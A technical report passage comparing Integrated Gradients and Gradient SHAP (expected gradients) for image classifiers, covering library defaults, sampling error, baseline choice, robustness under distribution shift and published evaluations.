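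Software libraries offer the same procedure for explaining a finished network. Captum, a library for networks written in PyTorch, calls it GradientShap, and SHAP, a Python library for several Shapley-based methods, calls it GradientExplainer. The steps are:

1. Take a copy of the image and, if desired, add random noise to it.
2. Draw a baseline $x'$ at random from the background set.
3. Draw a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the same for all pixels, and form the blend $x' + \alpha(x - x')$.
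4. Take the gradient of the chosen output at the blend.
5. Multiply the gradient, entry by entry, by the image minus the baseline.
6. Repeat $n$ times and average the results.

The blends often look like double exposures. If the baseline is a photograph of a bicycle and the image shows a dog, the gradient at $\alpha = 0.5$ measures how the network responds to a half-transparent dog on a half-transparent bicycle. The training data contain few such pictures, so even for an ordinary test image, much of the map depends on how the network behaves on images unlike those it was trained on.

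When noise is switched on, Captum adds a fresh sample for every draw, and the noisy copy replaces the image in both the blend and the subtraction. The scores then sum, on average, to the mean output for the noisy copies minus the mean output for the background set. According to Captum's description, the method adds white noise to each input, but the default standard deviation is 0.0, so there is no noise unless the user changes the setting. The corresponding setting in SHAP, local smoothing, is also 0 by default.

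The default number of draws varies much more. It is 5 in Captum, 200 in SHAP and 50 in the R package innsight, where GradSHAP is another name for *Expected Gradients*.

Neither Captum nor SHAP supplies a background set. An older version of Captum's reference pages describes an all-zero baseline for users who provide none, but the current code requires users to provide a baseline. The phrase "Captum's default settings" therefore specifies five draws without noise, but not what the image was compared with.

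The libraries' own examples differ widely on this point. Captum's uses a background set of 20 random-noise images and five draws, so at most five of the images can influence any one map. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* uses 50 ImageNet photographs and 200 draws. The set includes the two photographs being explained, so each is occasionally drawn as its own baseline, and that draw contributes 0. This shrinks the exact scores by only 2%. A bigger difference is that SHAP's example scores values inside the network rather than pixels, although the procedure is otherwise the same.

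### Error from a limited number of draws

Suppose the first draw in the $x_1 x_2$ example is the baseline $(0, 0)$ with $\alpha = 0.3$. The blend is $(0.6, 0.3)$, where the gradient is $(0.3, 0.6)$. Multiplying by the distances 2 and 1 gives the scores $(0.6, 0.6)$, which total 1.2. This matches neither the exact total of 1.5 nor the total of 2 for that baseline alone. Completeness holds for the average over all draws, but the total from a single draw can be far from the exact total.

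A draw from $(0, 0)$ gives $(2\alpha, 2\alpha)$, which ranges from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$, while a draw from $(1, 1)$ always gives $(1, 0)$. The standard deviation of a single draw is therefore 0.41 for the first score and 0.65 for the second. Averaging $n$ independent draws divides both standard deviations by $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

| Number of draws | Where it comes from | Typical error of first score (exact value 1) | Typical error of second score (exact value 0.5) |
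|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Captum's default | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 50 | innsight's default | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 100 | Maps in Erion and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 200 | SHAP's default | 0.03 | 0.05 |

At Captum's default, the typical error of the second score is more than half of the score itself. The square-root rule also applies to real networks, but these percentages do not, because the size of the error depends on how much the gradients vary between baselines and along the paths.

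Part of the error comes from the position on the path and part from the choice of baseline. Captum can report a convergence delta, which checks completeness but detects only the error from the position on the path. For each draw, it compares the sum of the scores with the output for the image minus the output for the baseline drawn. Suppose all five draws select $(1, 1)$, which has a chance of 1 in 32. Every draw then gives $(1, 0)$, which sums to 1, and the difference in output is also 1. The delta is 0 for all five, even though the second input has lost its entire score. A large delta for a single draw is normal, and only the average over the draws is informative about the finished map.

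With few draws, an image's attribution map may also contain traces of the baselines. Each draw multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and one baseline, so the outline of a bicycle in a baseline can appear in the map for a photograph of a dog. The outline fades only when the average includes enough other baselines.

Any measurement of Gradient SHAP's stability has to account for this sampling error. One way is to run the method twice on each original image and use the difference between the two maps as a reference level. Another is to fix the random seed, which SHAP allows, so that the original and altered images share the same baselines and positions. Much of the sampling error then cancels, which makes the effect of the alteration easier to see. However, users who do not fix the seed will find the maps less stable than such an experiment suggests.

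### A background set of one zero image

If the background set contains only an all-zero image and the noise is off, the baseline is the same in every draw and only the position on the path is random. Gradient SHAP is then a random estimate of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. Both methods approximate the same map, so any difference between their computed maps comes from the approximation.

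With a single baseline, Gradient SHAP is a less efficient estimate than IG with evenly spaced steps. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, the exact scores are $(1, 1)$. IG with 100 evenly spaced steps gives 1.01 for each. With 100 random draws, the typical error is 0.06, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 3,300 draws. Random positions are worthwhile only when the baseline varies too, because each gradient then samples a new baseline as well as a new position.

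With a single zero baseline, the blank scores also return. Captum's documentation recommends a background set of more than one image, but the program accepts a single one. If a study uses one zero baseline for both methods and reports that Gradient SHAP is less stable than IG, it has measured the effect of too few draws, not of averaging over baselines. With noise added to the image, Gradient SHAP instead estimates the average of IG over noisy copies of the image, but the baseline is still zero.

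### What "SHAP" in the name claims

SHAP is short for Shapley additive explanations, and Captum cites Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) as the paper behind its method. "Additive" means that the explanation is a constant plus one score per feature. Expected gradients is additive because the mean background output plus all the scores equals the output for the image. "Shapley" is a stronger claim, and both libraries describe their results only as approximations of SHAP values.

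A Shapley value requires the network's output when only some of the pixels are present, but networks accept only complete images. Fiddler's *Integrated Gradients vs SHAP* explains that SHAP takes the missing values from samples of the training data and averages the outputs. In the running example, where missing inputs are taken from the background set, the average output is 0.5 with both inputs missing, 1 with only $x_1 = 2$ present, and 0.5 with only $x_2 = 1$ present. With both present, the output is 2.

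| Order | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Shapley value (mean) | 1 | 0.5 |

The result is $(1, 0.5)$, which equals the expected gradients. This agreement depends on the form of the function and fails for the earlier example of $x_1^{100} x_2$. In general, the two agree for any background set if the function is a sum of terms that each either involve one pixel, in any form, or multiply several different pixels, each to the first power. Linear functions meet this condition and nearly linear functions nearly do, so near-linearity is enough for a good approximation, but it is not always necessary, as in the case of $x_1 x_2$.

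Deep networks generally do not meet the condition. Even $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a network can compute with a single ReLU as $x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, violates it. In the earlier example at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, every draw of Gradient SHAP gives $(1, 0)$, so taking more draws does not bring the result closer to the Shapley value, $(0.5, 0.5)$.

The gap exists because the Shapley value switches each pixel on all at once. Suppose instead that we cut each pixel's change into a thousand small slices, treat each slice as a separate player and switch the slices on in random order. When half of them are on, nearly every pixel is about halfway to its final value, and the same holds for any other fraction. The image therefore moves almost along the straight line from the baseline to the final image. In the limit of infinitely many slices, this gives the Aumann-Shapley rule, which is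 IG. SHAP's documentation describes IG as an extension of Shapley values to games with infinitely many players, and says that its values differ a bit from SHAP values. For functions such as the minimum, the difference can be larger than that.

The Shapley calculation above filled in the missing input regardless of the known input's value. One could instead use only background images that match the known pixels. For example, suppose the model is $f = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, and we explain the input $(1, 1)$ with the same background set $\{(0, 0), (1, 1)\}$. Expected gradients gives $(0.5, 0)$. The Shapley value based on matching images is $(0.25, 0.25)$, because $x_2 = 1$ occurs in this background set only when $x_1 = 1$, so learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1.

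This function is linear, so the disagreement comes from the dependence between the two inputs. If they were independent in the background data, knowing $x_2$ would reveal nothing about $x_1$, and both ways of filling the gap would give $(0.5, 0)$. Captum's documentation states that GradientShap assumes independent features, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are far from independent. This matters only to someone who wants the attributions that the version based on matching images would give. Those attributions credit an input that the model ignores, so someone who wants to know which pixels a network uses loses little without them.

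Captum's other stated assumption is that the "explanation model" is linear, meaning that the feature effects add up. The classifier itself need not be linear. Expected gradients can be defined without assuming independence or near-linearity. These assumptions matter only when the scores are read as Shapley values. The version that ignores the pixels present requires near-linearity, and the version that takes them into account requires independence as well. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) describes several Shapley values, so a "SHAP" map should be labelled with the one it approximates.

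### Different background sets under one name

Some people use noisy copies of the image being explained as baselines, instead of images from the training data. An earlier version of *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020) describes adding Gaussian noise to the image in this way as a common choice. The paper analyses seven methods and describes only expected gradients as having an unbiased baseline, because the average distance between image and baseline no longer depends on how bright a pixel is.

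But that average distance is zero. For a linear model, the exact score of each pixel is its weight times the average distance, so the whole map is 0. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, both exact scores are also 0 if the noise in the two inputs is independent. Completeness still holds, because the mean output over the noisy copies is also 2 and there is no difference to divide between the inputs. Any nonzero score must come from curvature in the network or from sampling error. With training images as baselines, expected gradients shows why the output for this picture differs from the output for a typical picture, whereas with noisy copies it shows only why the output differs from that for slightly altered versions of the same picture.

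### Weighting the baselines

Expected gradients gives equal weight to every image in the background set. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, object that some baselines produce informative maps for a given image while others mostly add noise, so an equal average dilutes the useful ones. They propose to test each baseline on the image in question:

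1. Compute the IG map for that baseline.
2. Replace pixels with a neutral value, starting from the highest score, until the network's output for the class falls to half.
3. Count the pixels that this took, and make the baseline's weight proportional to 1 divided by the count.

If one baseline's map halves the output after 1,000 pixels and another's after 3,000, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Giving these weights to $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ in the running example would change the scores from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(1, 0.75)$. The total would be 1.75, which is the output minus the weighted mean of the baseline outputs.

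Tran and colleagues tested the method on seven networks using correctly classified images from ImageNet and COCO, another collection of labelled photographs. They measured deletion, where lower is better, and overlap, the share of the highest-scored pixels that lie inside the object's outline. On average across the networks, weighting improved deletion from 0.058 to 0.043 and overlap from 0.41 to 0.46. Both measures improved on every network. Weighting increased the computing time per image from 0.6 seconds to about 3.5.

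The background set in these tests consisted of six artificial pictures rather than training images: black, white, the median colour of the image, the average colour of its corners and two samples of random noise. Such a mixed set plausibly includes some poor baselines, but it is much less clear that a set of ordinary photographs would gain as much from weighting.

The deletion result is also partly circular. The weights are higher for baselines where removing the map's top pixels makes the output fall quickly, and deletion measures the same thing. Overlap is more independent, but a map that highlights the object scores well even if the network relies on the background. The search for the halfway point assumes that removing more pixels always lowers the output, but the probability for the reflex camera rose when part of the picture went black.

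Another comparison suggests that most of the benefit comes from using several baselines rather than from weighting them. Tran and colleagues combined their weights with Important Direction Gradient Integration, the method that divides the change in output at each step among the pixels. Its deletion score improved from 0.070 with one baseline to 0.053 with six equally weighted baselines, and to 0.050 when the six were weighted by their method.

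When images differ from the training data, weighted averages are harder to compare than equal averages because the weights depend on the network's response to each image. Noise or fog can therefore change the weights as well as the individual maps. The scores for the clean and corrupted versions of an image then add up to differences from two different reference levels, even though the background set is the same. Tran and colleagues list distribution shift among the conditions they have yet to test.

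## How a change in the test image enters each map

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the IG formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the gradients accumulated along the path. A change in the test image can affect an attribution score through either factor. Brightening a pixel changes the distance for that pixel alone, but it also moves the whole path, which can change the accumulated gradient of every other pixel. Expected gradients, which Gradient SHAP estimates, averages both effects over the background set. Derivations below without a named source are original to this report and use exact scores, free of sampling error.

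### Models without interactions

In a linear model, $f = w \cdot x + b$, IG scores pixel $i$ as $w_i$ times the difference between its value and the baseline. Expected gradients uses the pixel's mean over the background images in place of the baseline. If the image changes by $d$ and the baselines stay fixed, both scores change by $w_i d_i$. The two maps can differ, but the difference between them is the same for every test image, shifted or not.

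Curvature alone does not make the two methods' scores change by different amounts. Suppose the model adds up a separate curve for each pixel, $f = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots$ The IG score of pixel $i$ is then $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$, and changing the pixel by $d_i$ adds $g_i(x_i + d_i) - g_i(x_i)$ whatever the baseline. With $f = x_1^2 + x_2$, moving $x_1$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to its score under both methods. The changes can differ only if pixels interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Deep networks contain many interactions, since even a single $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has one.

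Two attribution maps can change by the same amount and still get different stability scores. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ and the image $(0.9, 0.6)$, a black baseline gives IG scores of $(0.9, 0.6)$. If the background images average $(0.5, 0.1)$, the expected gradients scores are $(0.4, 0.5)$. Brightening $x_2$ by 0.4 changes the IG scores to $(0.9, 1.0)$, which reverses the order of the pixels. The expected gradients scores become $(0.4, 0.9)$, so their order stays the same. Expected gradients would therefore look more stable under rank correlation, although both maps changed by $(0, 0.4)$.

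By completeness, the change in each map sums to $F(x + d) - F(x)$ for any model, provided the baselines are fixed. Subtracting the map for $x$ from the map for $x + d$ cancels the output at the baseline in IG and the mean output over the background set in expected gradients. If expected gradients adds more than IG to one pixel, it must add less elsewhere.

In a region where a network is linear, the plain gradient is constant, but the output still varies with the image, so scores that sum to it, as completeness requires, must vary too. Srinivas and Fleuret proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that no map with one score per input can in general be both complete and constant within such regions. It would therefore be unfair to fault IG or Gradient SHAP for changing where a plain gradient map does not.

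### A shift in one pixel

The running example $f = x_1 x_2$ has an interaction. If the image changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$, only $x_2$ increases and the output rises from 2 to 4.

| Method and baselines | Scores at (2, 1) | Scores at (2, 2) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (+1, +1) |
| Expected gradients, background {(0, 0), (1, 1)} | (1, 0.5) | (1.75, 1.75) | (+0.75, +1.25) |
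| Expected gradients, background redrawn as {(0, 1), (1, 2)} | (1, 0.5) | (2.5, 0.5) | (+1.5, 0) |

With the fixed background, the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives $(2, 2)$, as in IG. The straight path from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$ has an average gradient of $(1.5, 1.5)$ and a distance of $(1, 1)$, so the scores are $(1.5, 1.5)$. The mean of the two maps is $(1.75, 1.75)$.

Each change sums to 2, the rise in output, but the split between the two pixels differs. For a baseline $(a, b)$, raising $x_2$ by $d$ adds $d(x_1 - a)/2$ to the score of $x_1$ and $d(x_1 + a)/2$ to the score of $x_2$. Neither term contains $b$, so in this model the baseline affects the split only through $a$, its value for the unchanged pixel.

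Half of the IG increase goes to $x_1$, which is equally bright in both images. This attribution is correct because a bright $x_2$ makes $x_1$ count for more, so the contribution of $x_1$ relative to black has grown. Subtracting the clean map from the shifted one therefore does not show where the shift occurred.

Using the clean image as the baseline for the altered one shows the effect of the shift itself. IG from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$ gives $(0, 2)$. The scores again sum to the change in output, and pixels the shift left unchanged score exactly 0. This works only if the altered image has a matching original.

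### Fixed and redrawn background sets

A hospital that installs a classifier trained elsewhere has to choose between keeping the old background images and collecting its own. The last row of the table covers the second option, with $x_2$ raised by 1 in every picture and the background taken from these shifted pictures. From $(0, 1)$, the distance to $(2, 2)$ is $(2, 1)$ and the average gradient is $(1.5, 1)$, so their elementwise product is $(3, 1)$. From $(1, 2)$, the distance is $(1, 0)$ and the average gradient is $(2, 1.5)$, so the product is $(2, 0)$. The mean attribution is $(2.5, 0.5)$.

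The score of $x_2$ stays at 0.5 even though $x_2$ is the pixel that changed. Its value rose by the same amount in the image and in the baselines, so its distance from each baseline is unchanged. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ equals $x_1$, which did not change. The entire increase in the total score therefore goes to $x_1$. The total rises by 1.5 rather than 2 because the mean output over the background set also rose, from 0.5 to 1. In a linear model, no score would change, since $d_i$ cancels in each one.

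The right background depends on the question. With the original background, the map explains why the output for this slide differs from the average output on training slides. A new stain shared by every local slide can account for much of that difference. With local background images, the map explains why this slide's output differs from the average for slides from the same hospital, and the shared stain mostly cancels. The original background is therefore needed to find out whether the stain causes false alarms, while local images are better for seeing how one slide differs from others at the same hospital.

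Local images may differ from the training images in more than staining. If more of the new hospital's slides contain tumours, the average output for "tumour" over its slides is probably higher, which lowers the sum of the scores for a given slide, even if the hospital stains its slides exactly as the others do.

IG's black baseline can't be redrawn to match a new data set, as Gradient SHAP's background can. An experiment that redraws the background for each data set therefore changes the reference images for only one method, and any difference that then appears between the two maps could come from that choice alone.

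### Changed maps with unchanged outputs

If a network gives the same output for a picture and its mirror image, the map should flip along with the picture. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) proves this for IG when the baseline looks the same after the flip, and notes that the result extends to expected gradients. A plain black image meets this condition, but a photograph usually doesn't, so a background set of photographs must include a mirrored copy of each.

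Swapping the two inputs of $x_1 x_2$ is a simple analogue of flipping an image. When $(2, 1)$ becomes $(1, 2)$, the output stays at 2. With the background $\{(0, 0), (1, 1)\}$, the scores correctly swap from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 1)$. With the asymmetric background $\{(0, 0), (1, 0)\}$, they change from $(0.75, 1.25)$ to $(0.5, 1.5)$, although a correct swap would give $(1.25, 0.75)$.

A map can also jump when the image hardly changes, but Lundstrom and colleagues show that this can't happen if the network's gradient varies smoothly. Let $M$ be the largest effect that pixel $i$ ever has on the output per unit of brightness, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of size $\epsilon$ in the image moves the score of pixel $i$ by at most $(M + L/2)\,\epsilon$. $M$ comes from the distance factor and $L/2$ from the accumulated gradients.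 The limit is the same for every baseline, so it also holds for an average over baselines.

The guarantee can fail for networks with ReLU or max components, because their gradients jump at the kinks. For example, with the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and a black baseline, IG gives $(1.001, 0)$ at $(1.001, 1)$, because $x_1$ is the larger value along the whole path. At $(1, 1.001)$ it gives $(0, 1.001)$. All the attribution moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$, even though the output is the same for both images and no pixel changes by more than 0.001.

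Averaging over baselines can remove this jump. With the background $\{(0.2, 0), (0, 0.2)\}$, the scores change only from $(0.403, 0.398)$ to $(0.398, 0.403)$. One baseline lies on each side of the kink, so each path stays on its baseline's side until just before the end. With the background $\{(0, 0), (1, 1)\}$, both baselines lie on the kink, and most of the jump remains.

Real networks have many kinks. According to *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), work from 2019 found that IG maps can change substantially when the output barely changes, and traced this to the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear regions. A varied background set should reduce these jumps, because the paths from different baselines approach the image from different directions. A few draws would reduce them much less and would add sampling error.

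### Constant offsets and the meaning of zero

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration, in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, that shifting the pixel values can change a map without changing the output. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel value, giving a range of −1 to 0, and built a second network to match. It has the same weights, but the constants in its first layer change from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$, where $m$ is the offset (−1 for every pixel), which cancels the offset exactly. Both networks therefore have the same outputs and gradients for each digit, and both classify 98.3% correctly.

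Kindermans and colleagues proposed that a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does, a requirement they call input invariance. The plain gradient met this requirement. IG failed it with an all-zero baseline but met it when the baseline was a uniform image of the lowest pixel value in the data set, which they call black.

The failure occurs because zero represents a different color for each network. In MNIST, where digits are white on black, zero means black when pixel values run from 0 to 1 and white when they run from −1 to 0. The second network's zero-baseline map is therefore the first network's map with a white baseline. In the running example, subtracting 1 from both inputs turns $(2, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$ and the model into $(x_1 + 1)(x_2 + 1)$. The zero baseline now corresponds to $(1, 1)$ in the original inputs, so the scores change from $(1, 1)$ to $(1,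 0)$. Moving the baseline to $(-1, -1)$ restores the original scores.

In a distribution shift, the network stays fixed and its outputs usually change. Here the network changed along with the data, so this is not strictly a distribution shift. But the same fault can affect a comparison of two data sets or two networks that use different preprocessing and a "zero" baseline.

Kindermans and colleagues then made IG fail with the black baseline as well, by adding an offset that varied from pixel to pixel. After they added a checkered pattern to every digit and adjusted the network to cancel it, the pattern appeared in the IG maps. They also computed an offset from a hand-drawn cat so that, for one chosen digit, the gradient multiplied by the new pixel values would show the cat. They limited the offset to between −0.3 and 0.3 to keep the digit visible. The IG maps for this digit showed a cat with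 either baseline. A uniform baseline doesn't contain the cat, so subtracting it from the image doesn't remove the cat.

Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, did not help either. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it was applied to. For the same reason, the noise in Gradient SHAP should not fix the problem. Kindermans and colleagues suggested normalising the data to undo the offset, but acknowledged that this is not a systematic solution because it would not correct for other transformations.

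They did not test Gradient SHAP, but the outcome follows from its formula. If the background set consists of images from the transformed data, each baseline contains the same cat as the digit, so subtracting the baseline removes the cat. The second network also responds to each blend as the first did to the original blend. Gradient SHAP therefore passes for any constant offset, uniform or not. If the background is all zeros, or random noise without the offset, it fails as IG does.

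*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) replies directly that the test "lacks fairness", because Kindermans and colleagues recomputed the black baseline after shifting the data but left the zero baseline unchanged. Tan repeated the experiment, shifted the zero baseline by the same uniform amount, and recovered the original map.

Tan also reports that the map could not be recovered after a cross-shaped offset, even with the same cross added to the baseline. This is hard to accept, because affine scale invariance, the axiom that changing units must not change the scores, applies to each pixel separately. If the first layer cancels the cross exactly, the two maps must agree. Lundstrom and colleagues list the axiom among the properties of averages over baselines as well. Tan's theoretical argument considers only baselines of one uniform value, none of which matches the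 old baseline once the data contain a cross. The experimental failure more likely comes from an implementation detail, such as an incomplete adjustment of the network.

Tan proposes searching for the image that makes the class probabilities as equal as possible and using it as the baseline. Because this baseline is computed from the model, it should shift with any offset that the model cancels. Tan tested it by replacing high-scoring pixels and measuring how much the network's certainty fell. On MNIST with a fully connected network, the new baseline averaged 0.321, against 0.272 for zero and 0.250 for black. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached 0.445, slightly less than the 0.451 for plain Gaussian noise. The replacement pixels came from the proposed baseline itself, which may favour it.

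### Blends outside the training data

Even with a well-specified baseline, both methods depend on how the classifier responds to intermediate images, which are dimmed photographs in IG and blends of two photographs in Gradient SHAP. Training constrains the classifier's behaviour on these images only indirectly, so two networks that agree on every natural photograph could respond differently to them and produce different maps.

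The path from the baseline to the test image can pass through images unlike the training data, and a shifted test image makes this worse. A path from a black baseline to an ordinary photograph at least ends near the training data, but if the photograph is foggy, both ends may be far from it. Using training photographs as the background set starts each path at a training image, although the images in the middle are still blends of two photographs.

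Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, isolated the effect using a function of two inputs with a single bump. They moved the bump around a circle centred on the baseline and recorded the attribution at the fixed point $(1, 1)$. The IG scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point, even though the bump was far from the point itself. They call the resulting streaks in the attributions "shadows".

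Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces each single image on the path with a cloud of noisy images. For photographs it works as follows:

1. Start with pure noise around the average pixel value, with a standard deviation of 1 in normalised units.
2. Move the centre of the cloud towards the photograph while shrinking the noise, until the standard deviation reaches 0.25.
3. At each of 50 steps, draw 10 noisy images and estimate how the network's average output responds to each pixel's centre and to its noise level.
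4. Add up both effects for each pixel along the path.

Reveal-IG's scores sum to the network's average output for the final cloud of images minus its average output for the first. A bump in the output along the straight line used by Integrated Gradients affects only some of the images in the early, wide clouds, so it has less influence on the scores. In the two-input test, its effect became weaker but did not vanish. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, Reveal-IG was the best or second-best method on every measure that Murphy and Shrestha report.

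Reveal-IG does not keep the path inside the training data, since images with independent noise in each pixel look even less like photographs than a dimmed picture does. Its advantage is that no single odd image has much effect on the scores. It also explains the average output for noisy copies of the photograph rather than the output for the photograph itself. For $x_1 x_2$, a straight path for the centres gives the same scores as IG, both before and after the shift, because the average product of two independent noisy values is the product of their centres.

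*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines the path through the network's predictions instead. As in Tan's proposal, the reference is equal probability for every class. The method sets out a series of intermediate predictions from the actual prediction to this reference, along the shortest route in a standard geometry for probabilities. It then alters the photograph's pixels in small steps so that the network's predictions roughly follow the series, and accumulates gradients along the way. Limits on the step size and penalties on rough textures keep the images from changing erratically, but nothing guarantees that they resemble training images.

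The program builds the path outwards from each picture, so the paths for a clean photograph and its foggy copy generally end at different reference images. The scores in each map sum to the output for the picture minus the output at the endpoint of its path. The difference between the two maps therefore sums to the change in output between the pictures minus the change in output between the endpoints, just as with a redrawn background.

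### Predicting the response to a changed image

The discussion so far has covered how a shift in the image changes the map. People also want to use the attributions for a clean X-ray to predict how the network would respond if a watermark were removed or the exposure rose.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that attribution scores cannot both be complete relative to a baseline and depend only on the model's behavior near the image. For example, a model's output might jump from 0 to 1 when $x_1$ passes 0, with the baseline at $x_1 = -1$ and the image at $x_1 = 1$. The output is flat near the image, so a local score would be 0, but completeness requires the scores to sum to 1.

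*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this tension into a general result. Someone sees the score of one feature and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the image, for instance that the output rises with that feature or that it falls. The chance of a correct answer is $p$ for the worst-case rising model and $q$ for the worst-case falling model. With any complete and linear attribution method, $p + q$ is at most 1, which is the value a fair or biased coin flip gives. The paper's formula for IG averages over a distribution of baselines, so it also covers expected gradients.

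Suppose two models each take a one-pixel image, with a baseline of 0 and a test value of 0.8. Model A computes $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 to 0.9 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.7, then falls with a slope of −1, so its output at 0.8 is also 0.8. A complete method must give the pixel a score of 0.8 in both models. But brightening the pixel slightly raises A's output and lowers B's, so the plain gradient is +1 for A and −1 for B.

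The theorem requires two assumptions. First, the baselines must include values outside the range of changes being considered. This holds for a bright pixel with a black baseline. It fails for a black pixel with a black baseline, but IG then gives the pixel a score of 0 for every model, which is no more informative. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions such as B. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and their weights can be recovered from the scores. The result extends from single features to groups, so it applies to fog as well as to one pixel.

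The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that completeness and linearity can't guarantee informative maps, though the maps of a trained network may still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for the simple models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. Under mild conditions on the baselines, a complete and linear score has the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time.

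They also tested trained networks on MNIST, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. For each data set, they trained 10 networks and examined 10 pixels in each of 20 test images, changing each pixel's value by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They tested whether the scores predicted if brightening a pixel would raise the output more than darkening it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that pixel. IG used 20 steps and two baselines, all zeros and every pixel at its minimum, which should be nearly the same black picture for images scaled from 0 to 1. IG performed close to chance, as did a version of SHAP that masks groups of pixels. They did not test Gradient SHAP.

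The image results are weaker evidence against IG than they look. Plain gradients also performed near chance, although they should do well for small enough changes. A single pixel has very little effect on most image classifiers, so the task may have been too hard for any method. On tabular data, where each feature matters more, gradients sometimes did much better than IG.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives the theorem less weight because it relies on highly complex models, where a simple summary can be expected to fail. The paper offers its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Its criticism of the theorem seems overstated, since Model B needs only one bend and the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues uses piecewise linear functions of the same kind.

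Their remedy is to test the network directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs can test whether changing the 10 pixels of a watermark by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The test detects such an effect at least 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output never changes faster than the pixels do. Most of the runs search for a harmful combination of pixel values. A reproducible shift, such as a particular fog filter, needs no search, because running the network on the clean and foggy pictures gives the change in output exactly.

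## How far the two maps differ on ordinary test images

Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP can give different maps even for a photograph that resembles the training data. Researchers need to know how large this difference is before they attribute a difference on shifted images to the shift. Much of the difference on ordinary images comes from the baselines, and the simplest way to see their effect is to vary the baseline of a single method.

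### One method with several baselines

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, ran IG on ImageNet photographs with different baselines, including black images, blurred copies of the photograph, copies with Gaussian noise added, images of uniform random noise, and training images. They also used a maximum-distance baseline, which sets each colour value to the end of its range that is farther from the photograph's value. They argue that each baseline represents a different idea of what a missing pixel is.

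The two-pixel blackbird model, $f = (1 - x_1)x_2$ at $(0, 1)$, gives exact scores for most of these choices. In the table below, the blurred baseline sets both pixels to their average, and the two noise rows are averages over many noise images.

| Baseline | Score of bird pixel | Score of sky pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blurred | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
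| Uniform noise | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Photograph plus Gaussian noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every alternative to black removes the lopsided split, but each has a drawback in a full photograph. Blurring barely changes a clear sky or a plain wall, so these areas score close to 0 and most of the credit goes to edges and texture. The maximum-distance image leaves no pixel with a blank score, but it looks like a harsh negative of the photograph that still shows the object's outline. A single image of uniform noise leaves speckles in the map. Gaussian noise around the photograph gives an average map of zero here, as it did for $x_1 x_2$.

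Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, still report no consensus on the best baseline.

### Overlap with the labelled object

Zhuo and Ge compared IG and expected gradients on ImageNet photographs with the network Inception-v3. IG used a black baseline, and expected gradients used images drawn at random from other classes. One measure was AUROC, here the chance that a random pixel inside the region people marked as the object scores higher than a random pixel outside it. This was 0.536 for IG and 0.666 for expected gradients. The share of the total score inside the region was 0.327 for IG and 0.431 for expected gradients.

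By the first measure, IG with a black baseline is barely better than guessing, and its blank scores on dark objects probably explain some of the gap. But expected gradients also highlighted objects that did not belong to the class, such as the player in a photograph labelled "sax". Zhuo and Ge count this as an error, but it would not be one if the network uses the player to recognise the saxophone.

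The advantage of expected gradients over IG varied with the images and the background set. On wafer maps, which show the pattern of defects on a silicon disc, expected gradients scored 0.850 with defect-free wafers as baselines, while IG scored 0.732. On photographs of faces, the two methods nearly tied, at 0.698 for expected gradients and 0.705 for IG. The baselines there were faces that differed in the attribute in question, such as black hair, but otherwise matched the test face as closely as possible.

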